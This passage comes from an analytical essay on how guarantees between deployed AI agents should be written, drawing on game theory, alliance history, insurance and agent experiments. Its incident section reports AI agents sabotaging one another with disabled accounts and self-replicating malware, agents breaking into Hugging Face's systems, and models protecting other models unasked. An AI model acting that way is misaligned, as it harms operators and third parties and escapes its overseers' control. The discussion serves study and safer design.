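In groups without bots, cooperation declined as usual, with contributions falling by about 3 percentage points a round. Contributions almost stopped falling in groups with one bot and rose in groups with two. Agents in groups with two bots underestimated the others' contributions by about 5 points more than agents in groups without bots, so overestimating the others' contributions does not explain the improvement.

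Strategic deviation, however, fell by about 4 points when bots were present. Hu and colleagues interpret this as moral hazard, in which the bots act as a safety net and the other agents become less willing to contribute relative to what they expect. The agents also used fewer words about risk in their written reasoning. In a final one-off game with strangers and no bots, most agents went back to acting in their own interest.

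The label is doubtful, because the measure can fall even if the agents don't become less generous. Suppose all ten players give 50 percent and expect 50 percent from one another, so their deviation is zero. If two of them are replaced with bots that give 100 percent, each remaining agent faces seven players who give 50 and two who give 100, an average of 61 percent. An agent that still gives 50 has a deviation of −11 points if it predicts that average correctly, and −6 points if its prediction is 5 points too low. Both drops are larger than the one in the experiment.

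The incentives also differ. In the provocation model, cover reduces how much the protected agent loses from each extra act of provocation. The bots don't change the incentive to be selfish, since a token put into the pool returns 0.3 with or without them. They make everybody richer, but a purely selfish player would give nothing in either case.

In one exception, GPT-4.1 gave more than it expected of others when contributions were public and the group had two bots. Hu and colleagues suspect that it was adapting to scrutiny. If so, a guarantor might restrain some protected agents just by telling them that others can see what they do, although this result comes from one model in one combination of conditions.

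Other models seem to contribute regardless of the incentives. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) put models in a group game about avoiding a shared loss, with scripted partners whose play made every contribution a waste. The best response was to contribute nothing, but none of the models did this, and two kept contributing after the outcome was settled. Telling the models that only their own payoff mattered eliminated most of their contributions in games with no risk. Even then, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from giving little when the risk was low to giving its fair share when the risk was high. A guarantee affects an agent's behavior by changing its risk, so there is no reason to expect a model that doesn't adjust to risk to become bolder when another agent covers for it.

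### Who gains from taking care

The best evidence that language models respond to their share of an outcome comes from *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026), which builds on the economist Bengt Holmström's theory of teams. In this theory, a worker bears the full burden of their own effort but receives only part of what it produces, so they may avoid effort that would benefit the team.

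In Malenfant's game, each agent has to choose among several options, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only the other agent can pay to check which one it is, and it can then post a warning. An agent that doesn't check can instead answer a question of its own for a reward.

To isolate the effect of incentives, Malenfant scripted the partner so that checking always led the team to succeed and not checking always led it to fail. Success is worth 1 to the two agents together, and the agent under study receives a share α of that. Let k be the price of a check. The agent then gets α − k if it checks and 0.35 if it answers its own question, so checking pays when

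α > 0.35 + k

At a price of 0.10, the agent needs a share of more than 45 percent for checking to be its better option. With a share of 40 percent, it would get 0.30 from checking and 0.35 from looking after itself. The check would still be worthwhile for the pair, since it produces 1 at a price of 0.10 and the share affects only how they divide the benefit.

Malenfant tested nine prices and a range of shares, with 3,015 decisions per model. Three models switched close to the predicted point. The table shows how often they checked just below, at and just above that point, with 405 decisions per cell.

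| Model | Checking loses the agent 0.05 | Checking makes no difference | Checking gains the agent 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.8% |

A guarantee changes an agent's share of an outcome in much the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent can spend 10 to confirm the supplier's stock before negotiating, which reduces the expected loss from a collapsed deal by 25. Without cover, the agent gains 15 by checking. If the reserve agent covers 80 percent of the loss, checking saves the purchasing agent only 5 and leaves it 5 worse off. An agent that behaved like GPT-5.6 Sol would stop checking, and the reserve agent would pay most of the resulting losses.

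Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 were exceptions, checking more than half the time at every share and price. Muse Spark checked 23 percentage points more often when its share was high than when it was low, while the difference for Fable was about 5 points. Fable checked in 97.9 percent of the decisions where checking lost it money, even though it had correctly identified which choice paid more. In its written reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the loss but prioritized keeping the other agent away from the unsafe option.

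Claude Opus 4.8's behaviour is harder to explain. It checked in 46.3 percent of all the decisions where checking lost it money, but in only 14.8 percent of those where the loss was 0.05, so it must have checked more often when the loss was larger. A model can evidently switch sharply near the break-even point and still behave elsewhere in ways that have little to do with payoffs.

The same model can also behave very differently in another version of the game. When both agents were language models and had to check, warn and heed warnings without a script, Fable checked in 55.6 percent of cases when checks were free, but in only 5.6 percent at a price of 0.15. GPT-5.6 Sol still checked in 98.9 percent of cases at that price, and in 4.4 percent at 0.40. So a guarantor couldn't infer from Fable's generosity in the scripted game that it would be careful with somebody else's money.

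These results make moral hazard in language models more plausible, at least for models that follow stated payoffs closely. But the prompts gave those payoffs in numbers, while a deployed agent would usually have to work out how a guarantee changes what it stands to lose. Malenfant's game also includes no rival, and a model that carelessly skips checks might still hesitate to threaten somebody. It is also unclear whether Fable's concern for safety would extend to a guarantor's finances.

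### When cover makes agents calmer

Protection can also remove a reason to act aggressively. A depositor who fears that a bank will fail has a reason to withdraw before everyone else does, and those withdrawals can cause the failure. Deposit insurance weakens that reason. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulated a bank run with language models as depositors. In the simulation, 81.3 percent of uninsured depositors withdrew their money, compared with 34.5 percent of insured ones.

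This experiment comes closest to comparing protected and unprotected agents, and the protected ones did less harm to others. The gap may partly reflect the models' training data, because the simulation covers Silicon Valley Bank, whose collapse in 2023 produced much commentary about uninsured depositors. Even with insurance, about a third of the protected agents withdrew their money.

In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) tested enforced promises between depositors, instead of insurance, as a way to prevent bank failures. Each simulation had one bank and 15 depositors, all using the same model, over 12 rounds. Across seven models, the bank failed in 77 percent of simulations when depositors could make no agreements, and in 26 percent when they could form coalitions whose members had to give notice before withdrawing.

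The depositors in a coalition covered for one another in a sense, because each gave up the ability to leave quickly, so they had less to fear from each other. However, the simulated bank couldn't use its new security to make riskier loans, which is how economists usually expect deposit insurance to cause moral hazard. Fu and colleagues therefore found the benefit of commitment in a setting where that kind of moral hazard couldn't arise.

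Fear could matter in conflicts between agents too. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), two or three agents repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as any of them attacked. Early attacks were common, even when the agents could first exchange public messages, and some agents openly justified striking before the others could. No agent had a guarantor. A credible promise of protection might prevent some of these attacks if fear of a first strike caused them, but it might encourage them if the agents wanted to dominate.

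A guarantee could therefore restrain an agent that would otherwise act aggressively out of fear, but embolden one seeking a gain. The purchasing agent is seeking a gain when it asks for a discount. It would be acting out of fear if it cancelled an order because it expected the supplier to cancel it anyway.

### Other explanations for the same behaviour

In a software experiment, AI agents with conflicting goals escalated without any guarantee of protection from another agent. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three copies of the same Claude model working on one Python program. Each was told to convert it into a different programming language, and at first none knew the others existed. Researchers observed them for four hours.

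The agents often tried to stop one another. According to *When AI Agents Clash*, they assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose, and some disabled their rivals' accounts. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that the conflict escalated to sabotage with self-replicating malware.

Conflicting instructions and a wrong guess about the other agents' motives were enough to produce a high level of aggression, so aggression at that level is not evidence that protection has an effect. The experiment doesn't rule out an additional effect of protection.

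Agents may also imitate their peers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and some cited their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. Anderson cautions that these agents may already have been inclined to misbehave.

A model can also become less careful just because it expects others to agree. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) examined 22,500 interactions and found that GPT-5.4's independent judgement declined sharply as the number of simulated peers grew. Another model showed no such effect. The decline depended on the model anticipating a consensus, not just on the presence of peers. A purchasing agent might likewise check its demands less carefully because the reserve agent seems to approve of them, even if the reserve agent has promised no money.

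The people who configure an agent may respond to cover even if the agent does not. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when a system can easily undo an agent's mistakes, its developers may let the agent act with less certainty about what the user wants, because asking for confirmation annoys users. The agent would then take more risks even though it weighs them the same way. The paper gives no experimental evidence for this, and notes that little research on multi-agent systems has examined how the ability to undo actions affects what agents are permitted to do.

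An agent without a formal guarantee may still have some protection. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* found that models sometimes act to protect another model without being asked. If agents come to expect such help, comparing agents that have a guarantee with agents that don't would understate how much protection changes their behaviour.

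## What happens when many agents guarantee one another?

When several agents guarantee one another, each is both a guarantor and a protected agent. Suppose ten purchasing agents form a pact in which each promises to join any conflict that another member has with a supplier. Every agent has an independent 5 percent chance of starting a conflict in a given period. The chance that none of them does is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60 percent, so in about 40 percent of periods at least one conflict starts and every member has to join. Without the pact, each agent would be in a conflict in 5 percent of periods.

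The ten agents still start one conflict every two periods on average, but each conflict now involves all ten. Mutual guarantees could be worthwhile if sharing a conflict among ten agents makes it less harmful, or if suppliers are more careful with ten agents than with one. But each member would have to start conflicts in about 0.5 percent of periods, instead of 5 percent, to spend no more time in conflict than it did alone.

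In the provocation model, members of a pact become less careful. If n members split every loss equally, the others cover (n − 1)/n of each member's losses. With b = 2 and L = 10, provocation rises from 0.2 for a lone agent to 0.4 in a pact of two, 0.6 in a pact of three and the maximum of 1 in a pact of five. Each member keeps the gain from its own provocation but bears a share of everyone's losses, so its net payoff falls from 0.2 alone to 0 in a pact of two, −0.6 in a pact of three and −3 in a pact of five or more. As before, these figures leave out any deterrence.

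### Copies of one model

The 40 percent figure also depends on the agents acting independently. Copies of one model in the same situation may well act alike. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), where language models represented voters, Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99 percent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 percent.

Suppose a price shock hits the whole market in 10 percent of periods. Each agent starts a conflict with a probability of 41 percent in those periods and 1 percent in the others, so its average is still 5 percent. The table compares this case with independent agents and with copies that always act alike.

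| How the ten agents behave | At least one conflict | Three or more at once |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 1.2% |
| Partly driven by a shared shock | 19% | 8.5% |
| Always alike | 5% | 5% (always all ten) |

When agents are similar, fewer periods have a conflict, but the conflicts happen together, when the guarantors are busy with their own. A shared fund that could pay for two conflicts at once would run out about once in 87 periods with independent agents and once in 12 with the shared shock. With identical agents, it would run out once in 20 periods, but it would face ten claims each time. An operator that saw only a few quiet months could easily conclude that the pact was safe.

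### Dragged in, or left alone

*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes two opposite ways in which alliances among several roughly equal powers go wrong. Both ideas come from the political scientist Kenneth Waltz. The Snyder here is Jack Snyder, not the Glenn Snyder who described entrapment and abandonment.

In chain-ganging, an ally that goes to war drags the others in because its defeat would cripple them too. A guarantor in that position cannot credibly make the usual threat to stay out. Waltz argues that Germany had to follow Austria-Hungary in 1914 because it would otherwise have been alone in the middle of Europe, and that Russia had to follow France for a similar reason.

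A guarantor may even encourage its ally to act more aggressively. After Russia gave France only tepid support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, French leaders came to fear abandonment more than entrapment. Some thought a war over the Balkans desirable because Russia would be sure to take part. When Austria mobilised part of its army in 1912, the French defence minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia's response was too weak.

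The opposite failure is buck-passing, in which each ally leaves the defence to the others. An ally may want to avoid the burden of fighting, or expect to be stronger than the rest once they have exhausted themselves. For example, when Hitler occupied the Rhineland in 1936, the French foreign minister told the British prime minister that this was Britain's chance to take the lead.

Christensen and Snyder argue that the outcome depends on whether governments think attackers or defenders have the advantage. If they think an attacker could win quickly, they expect an ally to need help at once, so they commit themselves in advance and ask few questions about who started the war. If they think defenders can hold out, each ally can wait. The theory fits both world wars, but it was built around those two cases, so they are a weak test of it. The theory also depends on leaders' beliefs about attack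 and defence, which by Christensen and Snyder's own account were almost exactly wrong both times.

Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* looked at more cases and found that, from 1816 to 1965, war was more likely when the major powers' alliances clustered into two blocs. This correlation has the same selection problem as the earlier comparisons of alliances.

The same distinction could apply to agents that buy different parts for one product. If a missing motor would stop production within minutes, the other agents have to help the motor buyer before they can find out who caused the dispute. If the factory has a month's supply of motors, each agent can wait for another to step in.

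Adding guarantors can make help less likely. Suppose that each guarantor gains 5 if the motor buyer is rescued and loses 1 by helping, and that one helper is enough. If the guarantors choose independently and in the same way, each will decide at random whether to help only if the chance that nobody else helps is one in five. With two guarantors, each helps 80 percent of the time, and nobody helps in 4 percent of cases. With ten, each helps only 16 percent of the time, and nobody helps in 17 percent of cases. Copies of one model may find it even harder to divide the work, because if they all reach the same decision, either everyone helps or nobody does.

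### Why a protected bystander may stay out

In the computing-queue experiment, two agents used reciprocal guarantees to shut out a third. A guarantee can also isolate an outsider by giving the outsider's potential allies less reason to help, as *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) shows in a model of divide-and-conquer.

The model starts with a rival and two agents it might attack. The rival would gain b₁ from defeating the first agent and b₂ from defeating the second. Both values lie between 0 and 1, and b₁ is at least as large as b₂. Only the rival knows the exact values. Each attack reduces the rival's payoff by c.

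The rival first decides whether to attack the first agent, which then surrenders or fights. If it fights, the second agent sees this and decides whether to join it. Unless the two have fought together, the rival can then attack the second agent. Each agent prefers fighting together to surrendering, and surrendering to fighting alone.

If the second agent knew it was next, it would join, and the first agent would fight because it could count on help. Only doubt about the rival's aims keeps the second agent out. An attack on the first agent shows that b₁ is at least c, but the second agent is in danger only if b₂ is at least c as well. If all the allowed values are equally likely, the probability of that is

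(1 − c) / (1 + c)

The second agent stays out of the fight if its chance of being the next target is at most κ, the expected loss from joining as a share of the loss from surrendering. In one of Che and colleagues' numerical examples, κ is 0.25. If attacking reduces the rival's payoff by 0.5, the second agent has a 33 percent chance of being next, so it joins. If the reduction is 0.7, the chance is 18 percent, so it stays out. A larger reduction can therefore isolate the first agent, because a rival that attacks anyway probably has a special reason for choosing that target.

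The next case adds a third agent, which has promised to help the second if the rival attacks it later. The credibility of that promise, t, is the probability that the help will be available. The second agent learns whether help is available only after the rival attacks. Che and colleagues assume that only two agents can fight together at a time.

A higher t makes waiting safer in two ways. It reduces the second agent's expected loss if the rival attacks, from the whole loss to 1 − (1 − κ)t of it. It also makes the rival less likely to attack, since the rival might have to fight two agents. The second agent stays out of the first fight if

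[1 − (1 − κ)t] × (chance that the rival attacks it later) ≤ κ

With c = 0.5 and the other values from their example, this condition holds once t reaches about 6 percent. The table shows what happens below and above that value.

| Credibility of the third agent's promise | Chance of an attack on the first agent | Chance of an attack on the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Just above 6% | 75% | 20% |
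| Above 56% | 75% | 0% |

If the promise to protect the second agent has less than a 6 percent chance of being kept, the first two agents would fight together, which deters every attack. Just above 6 percent, the second agent relies on the promise instead, even though it will almost certainly fail, and both agents are worse off than with no promise. A highly credible promise protects the second agent but still leaves the first to fight alone. If attacking lowers the rival's payoff by only 0.3, the second agent is more worried about being attacked next, and the cutoff rises to about 26 percent.

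These cutoffs show when isolation becomes possible, not when it must happen. In some cases, both joining and staying out are consistent with what everyone expects, and Che and colleagues then assume the outcome the rival prefers. The restriction to pairs matters less, because they also construct an example in which all three agents could fight together and the second still prefers to wait.

They see a similar incentive around Ukraine, which was outside NATO while many of its neighbours were members. They do not claim that NATO's enlargement caused the Russian invasion, and Western countries did give Ukraine broad support.

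A duty to help can remove the incentive to wait. In the two-agent version with c = 0.7, the second agent has an 18 percent chance of being next and would join only if that chance were above 25 percent. If the penalty for staying out is slightly more than 7 percent of the loss from surrendering, the second agent joins even though it still thinks it is probably safe.

### How many members must agree?

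A pact with a duty to help needs a way to decide whether an attack has happened. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, treats the decision like a medical test, which can miss a disease or find one that isn't there. Coalition members vote on whether to retaliate, and the coalition retaliates if enough vote yes. A low threshold makes help more certain and so deters more rivals, but it lets a few mistaken members start a conflict.

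In one of Aambø's cases, each of four members has a 60 percent chance of voting to retaliate after a real attack and a 20 percent chance after a false alarm. The rival gains B if it attacks and nobody retaliates, and loses C if the coalition retaliates. It attacks if the chance of retaliation is below B/(B + C). The last column gives the largest B that each rule can deter, as a multiple of C.

| Votes needed | Retaliation after a real attack | Retaliation after a false alarm | Largest gain deterred |
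|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97% | 59% | 38 × C |
| Two | 82% | 18% | 4.6 × C |
| Three (a majority) | 48% | 3% | 0.9 × C |
| Four (unanimity) | 13% | 0.2% | 0.15 × C |

Aambø scores each rule by subtracting the rate of retaliation after false alarms from the rate after real attacks. Requiring two votes out of four scores best here, and usually did in the other cases. Aambø calls this the majority rule, although half the votes is not a majority. If members were better informed, and voted yes after 85 percent of real attacks and 5 percent of false alarms, the two-vote rule would lead to retaliation after 99 percent of real attacks and 1.4 percent of false alarms.

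That score gives the two rates equal weight, which favors low thresholds too much if real attacks are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 suspicious incidents are attacks. In the 60 and 20 percent case, the two-vote rule leads to 41 justified retaliations and 172 mistaken ones. Requiring three votes leads to 24 justified and 26 mistaken. Suppliers deliver late much more often than they try to ruin a customer, so the choice of threshold could matter a great deal for purchasing agents. But the stricter rule might encourage more real attacks, in which case the figure of 50 would be too low.

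Aambø assumes that members vote independently, but acknowledges that this is highly unlikely in a real coalition. If the four members were copies that always voted alike, the coalition would retaliate after 60 percent of attacks and 20 percent of false alarms, regardless of the voting threshold or how many more copies were added.

Partial similarity also reduces the value of a vote. If γ is the correlation between voters' errors, *Odds Law* (2026) gives the number of independent voters that a group of n is worth as

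n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same material with an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

Using different models does not necessarily prevent agents from making the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), giving copies of one model different reasoning strategies did not help on competition mathematics either.

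These tests used questions with known answers, and nobody seems to have measured how strongly agents' errors are correlated when they judge who started a conflict. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses a model calibrated on the votes of 28 language models to show that shared errors can change which threshold minimizes expected loss. Aambø's threshold of two votes out of four may therefore not suit a pact of similar agents.

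### Protecting the unconditionally generous

Agents that can read one another's strategies may protect a third party without a pact or a vote. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a game in which each strategy is a short document in ordinary language. One player, the "dictator", receives 60 units and reads the other player's document, then either splits the money equally or keeps it all. Every strategy is paired with every other in both roles. Claude Opus 4.6 read each pair of documents and worked out what the dictator's strategy required. A player can therefore recognise a cooperative partner however the partner's document is worded, which is not possible in the simplest form of program equilibrium.

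One of the nine strategies, Generous, always shares. Another, Chivalry, treats each player as that player would treat Generous. If a player's document shows that it would take from Generous, Chivalry takes from that player. In effect, Chivalry guarantees retaliation on Generous's behalf. This creates little moral hazard, because Generous never takes from anyone.

A player may still gain by exploiting Generous. Glass assumes that a player values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. An exploiter gains ln 61 − ln 31, or about 0.68, by keeping all 60 units instead of 30 when it meets an unconditional cooperator. It loses ln 31, or about 3.43, when a protector refuses to share with it. Exploitation therefore brings a net gain if there are more than about 5.07 unconditional cooperators for each protector.

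The tournament came very close to this limit. A strategy called Cooperation coalition takes from players that are too generous, because they reward selfish ones. It kept the money in five more rounds than Mirror, which treats others as they would treat it. But Chivalry refused to share with Cooperation coalition, and that one refusal put Mirror narrowly in first place.

Chivalry and Cooperation coalition both share with ordinary cooperators and punish selfish players, but they take from each other because they have different rules for treating Generous. Two guarantors with different rules about whom to protect could conflict in the same way, even if neither was acting for its own gain.

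Glass also simulated populations in which strategies that did better became more common. Of 2,000 random starting points, 79.6 percent led to a population in which Generous had almost disappeared, and 20.4 percent led to one in which Chivalry protected Generous. For that protection to emerge, Chivalry usually had to start out more common than Cooperation coalition. In these simulations, every author wanted the highest payoff for themselves. When about 11 percent of authors instead cared only about the total payoff, the protective outcome disappeared.

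The language models only interpreted the documents, so the tournament does not show that an AI agent would choose to protect anyone. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 agreed with more than 96 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions. But all the documents were honest, and a deployed agent could publish one strategy and follow another. The limit of 5.07 depends on the formula for value. A purchasing agent that values every dollar equally gains as much by keeping the other half of the money as it loses from one refusal, so exploitation is profitable as soon as unconditional cooperators outnumber protectors.

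## How should guarantees between deployed agents be written and tested?

Anyone who sets up a guarantee should first check whether the rival would profit from a fight, because if it would, no promise of aid will deter it. For the purchasing agent, that means finding out what the supplier would lose in a breakdown.

Suppose the supplier's agent demands a price rise worth 60 and will end the contract if the purchasing agent refuses. A collapse costs the purchasing agent 200, as before, so without cover it does better to pay the 60. If the reserve agent covers 160 of the 200, refusing costs the purchasing agent only 40, so it refuses.

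Whether the supplier makes a demand that it expects the agent to refuse depends on its other customers. Suppose it earns 80 from this contract. If its next-best customer would bring in 50, it would lose 30 from a breakdown, so it won't make the demand. If its next-best customer would bring in 90, it would gain 10 from a breakdown, so it will. The table shows what the manufacturer, which owns both the purchasing agent and the reserve agent, loses in each case.

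| | Breakdown loses the supplier 30 | Breakdown gains the supplier 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No guarantee | 60 (the agent pays) | 60 (the agent pays) |
| Guarantee of 160 | 0 (the supplier makes no demand) | 200 (the deal collapses) |

The guarantee saves the manufacturer 60 against the first supplier and costs it 140 against the second. A manufacturer that can't tell them apart should therefore offer the guarantee only if it is more than 70 percent sure that it faces the first. Otherwise, it could still cover collapses that nobody chose, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, but it should exclude refused demands. A supplier with idle machines probably has more to lose than one with a waiting list. This is all theory and assumes that the supplier's agent works out its own interests correctly.

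The cover also has to exceed 140, because otherwise refusing would cost the purchasing agent more than paying. But any unconditional cover above 125 leads the agent to ask for the discount. No single amount meets both limits, so the guarantee needs further terms.

### The terms and what they cost

| Term | Failure it prevents | What it costs | Best support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to issue | The guarantor promises money that it can't or may not spend | Guarantees take longer to arrange | Experiments on AI agents' empty promises |
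| Trigger | The parties disagree about whether aid is due | An attack in an unlisted form goes uncovered | Theory |
| Conduct condition and log | The protected agent provokes the rival | Wrong refusals, and the work of keeping the log | Theory, and weak evidence from alliances |
| Share of the loss left with the agent | Carelessness that no log records | The agent keeps some risk, and deterrence weakens | Theory, and experiments in which some AI models responded to their share |
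| Ceiling | One guarantee drains the fund | Protection ends when the money does | Theory |
| Expiry date | A promise outlives the facts behind it | The rival can wait | Insurers' experience |
| Rule on release | An outsider cancels or revives the promise | Delay while the right person is away | Experiments with AI agents |
| Human approval | The guarantor pays by mistake or after manipulation | Delay, and doubt about whether aid will come | Research on human reviewers |

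Only a person or a fixed rule outside both agents should have the authority to issue a guarantee. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that language models tend to treat a request from another agent as authorised. A purchasing agent with no power to commit funds could therefore ask the reserve agent to commit them.

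An agent needs to check its authority more than once. In one example, a company mistakenly allows its buying agent to spend $20,000, then cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A reserve agent could similarly rely on an old balance after another claim has used half its fund. It should check its authority and its balance when it gives the promise and again when it pays.

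The trigger should use words that both companies understand the same way. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "deadline" can mean different things to two companies even when their software exchanges it without any error. "Cancelled" could likewise refer to a message announcing the cancellation or to the removal of the order from the supplier's system.

In this example, the conduct condition doesn't require very good detection, because the purchasing agent stops asking for discounts once it expects the reserve agent to catch about 18 percent of its requests. It is harder to deal with an agent that keeps its provocations out of the log, perhaps by having another agent make the demand, so the condition should cover anyone acting on the purchasing agent's behalf.

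Leaving part of the loss with the agent gives it a reason to take precautions, but can conflict with deterrence. The purchasing agent will make the earlier stock check, which costs 10 and saves 25, only if the guarantee covers less than 60 percent of the loss, but deterring the supplier takes more than 70 percent. The designer can avoid this conflict by making the stock check a condition of cover, since a log can record it. The agent's share of the loss is then needed only to encourage precautions that nobody thought to list.

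A ceiling and an expiry date both limit what the guarantor can lose, but a patient rival can exploit them. If the fund pays for only one collapse, the agent has no protection against the supplier's second demand. If the guarantee ends on the 30th, a supplier that knows the date can wait until the 31st to make its demand. Renewing the guarantee early and keeping the date from the supplier both help.

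The rule on release has the best evidence from AI agents. Wei and colleagues also tested what an assistant does when the person it made a promise to cancels the promise and a colleague then tells it to go ahead after all. Without a written policy, five of the six models acted on the colleague's word in 67 to 100 percent of runs, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 8 percent. A written policy helped some models but hardly changed the two most obedient ones. A release should therefore be final, and anyone who wants the protection back should have to arrange a new guarantee.

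A reserve agent should also record the status of each guarantee it gives and who last changed it. Gemma-4-12B carried out 53 percent of cancelled promises without a note, and 74 percent when it had a note of each open promise and the person it was owed to. That note still listed the promise as open after the cancellation. When the note also recorded the cancellation, the figure fell to 32 percent.

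Human approval, which looks like the safest term, can undo the others. The purchasing agent refuses the price rise only if it puts its chance of being paid above 87.5 percent, because 87.5 percent of 160 is 140. An approver who blocks more than one valid claim in eight would therefore end the deterrence if the agents noticed. It would help to let the approver refuse a claim only when the terms do not apply.

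The approver's workload matters too. If a thousand purchasing agents each have a 5 percent chance of a collapse in a given period, the approver receives about 50 claims. At 15 minutes each, that is over 12 hours of work. In the earlier example of a shared price shock, 41 percent of the deals would fail together, producing 410 claims and more than 100 hours of work. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers under this kind of load begin to approve by reflex. They suggest limiting each reviewer's load and adding known errors to the queue to see whether reviewers catch them.

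### What insurers have learned

Most of these terms have counterparts in insurance. The share left with the agent is a deductible, the conduct condition is an exclusion, and the log serves the same purpose as the device some car insurers use to record how a customer drives. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when such tools reduce harm by more than the insurance cover increases it. Trout's employer insures AI and so has an interest in the answer, although it did not fund the research.

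Some evidence suggests that monitoring works. Trout cites a study of American drivers in which the safer ones tended to volunteer for monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30 percent safer. If agents behaved the same way, an operator could learn something about how safe an agent is from whether it accepted a log, but there is no evidence yet that they would.

Insurers also charge riskier customers more. Unlike a flat fee, a fee for each discount request could restrain the purchasing agent. Suppose the reserve agent charges 32 per request, the amount that each one adds to its expected bill. Asking then leaves the purchasing agent 25 worse off than not asking, which is also what the request costs the manufacturer. If the discount were worth 60 instead of 20, asking would leave the agent and the manufacturer each 5 better off, so the agent would ask. A ban would block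 even this worthwhile request. But to set the fee, the reserve agent has to know how much each request raises the risk of a collapse.

The timing of the charge may also matter. Since 1975, American nuclear plants have had to share the losses from a major accident at any one of them, but they pay only after an accident. Trout notes that the operators didn't set up an effective body to police one another until after the Three Mile Island accident, when they also began paying premiums in advance. This is only one industry's history, but it suggests charging the purchasing agent when it makes the request.

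Trout expects insurers to struggle when insurance attracts attackers. A kidnapper who knows that a victim is insured can be more confident of a large ransom, and ransomware gangs can reason the same way. The evidence is thin, but anecdotes suggest that banning kidnap insurance may have reduced kidnapping, while insurers in some markets that allow it have worked hard to limit the problem.

A guarantee meant to deter should never reimburse a concession. Suppose the reserve agent reimbursed the purchasing agent for 80 percent of any price rise as well as 80 percent of the loss from a collapse. Refusing a rise of 60 would still cost the purchasing agent 40, but accepting it would cost only 12, so it would accept. The supplier could demand anything up to 200, as it could without a guarantee, and the fund would pay most of it. If the fund covers only refusals, the purchasing agent won't pay more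 than 40.

Trout also distinguishes harm from liability. An insurer that pays only when its customer is at fault can save money by preventing accidents or by making fault hard to prove, and some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who conceal damaging information. A guarantor whose promise depends on the protected agent's conduct has the opposite incentive, because it can avoid paying by finding that agent at fault. Neither the guarantor nor the purchasing agent should be able to edit the log.

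A deductible is also useless if the insured party no longer exists when the claim arrives. Insurers sold cover to companies that used asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the lawsuits came decades later, by which time a company might have closed. Software agents can disappear much faster, because an operator may replace one within weeks. If a defective part bought in January fails in March, the agent that bought it may no longer be running, so the operator should pay the uncovered share.

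The guarantee should also specify whether the incident or the claim has to happen before the expiry date. Some insurance policies cover any incident during the policy period, however late the claim, while others cover only claims made during the period. Covering incidents leaves the reserve fund exposed for longer, but covering only claims can leave the purchasing agent with nothing for a loss that appears a day after expiry. A short reporting period after the expiry date is a reasonable compromise.

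Insurers do the least to prevent small, frequent losses, because monitoring each customer costs too much. Trout finds the same pattern in studies of pollution insurance. Cover for frequent minor pollution sometimes increased it or at best reduced it slightly, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have prevented some of them. This is an argument for guaranteeing only large losses, but it may be weaker for software, where reading the log of a small deal costs almost nothing.

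Trout proposes that governments require AI companies to insure against catastrophes but bar them from using pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. A reserve agent that belongs to the manufacturer is much like a captive. Its payments only move money between two of the manufacturer's accounts, so they don't reduce the manufacturer's total potential loss, and no outsider checks the terms. The only reason for such a guarantee is to change how the two negotiating agents behave.

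### What the Australian report offers

Reid and colleagues state that they make no policy recommendations, but they list controls for companies whose agents deal with one another under shared rules. These include "agent commitment devices", which are mechanisms such as smart contracts that let agents make enforceable promises. The list also includes human approval before large or irreversible transactions, agreed standards of conduct, named arbitrators and periods in which either side can cancel.

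These controls can work against each other in a guarantee. If the guarantor can cancel after a conflict has begun, its promise is barely binding. A cancellation period is safer before the purchasing agent starts relying on the cover. Arbitration also works only at human speed, as the researchers acknowledge, and a production line may need replacement parts within hours.

One recommendation for agents that meet strangers on the open internet is to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. An agent that followed this advice would accept a guarantee from an unknown guarantor only if a third party already held the money.

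Reid and colleagues also suggest a control that uses cryptographic certificates to confirm a fact, such as sufficient funds, without revealing the balance. The supplier has to know about the guarantee to be deterred by it, but if it knows that refusal costs the purchasing agent exactly 40, it can demand 39 and get it. With a certificate, the supplier would know that the guarantee was real but not how much it covered.

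### A complete guarantee

The following guarantee puts these terms together for the purchasing agent. The dates and amounts are invented.

1. The manufacturer's treasurer authorises this guarantee. The reserve agent may not enlarge it, renew it or issue another.
2. The guarantee applies if the supplier cancels an accepted order or ends the contract between 1 and 30 November, and the purchasing agent reports this by 7 December.
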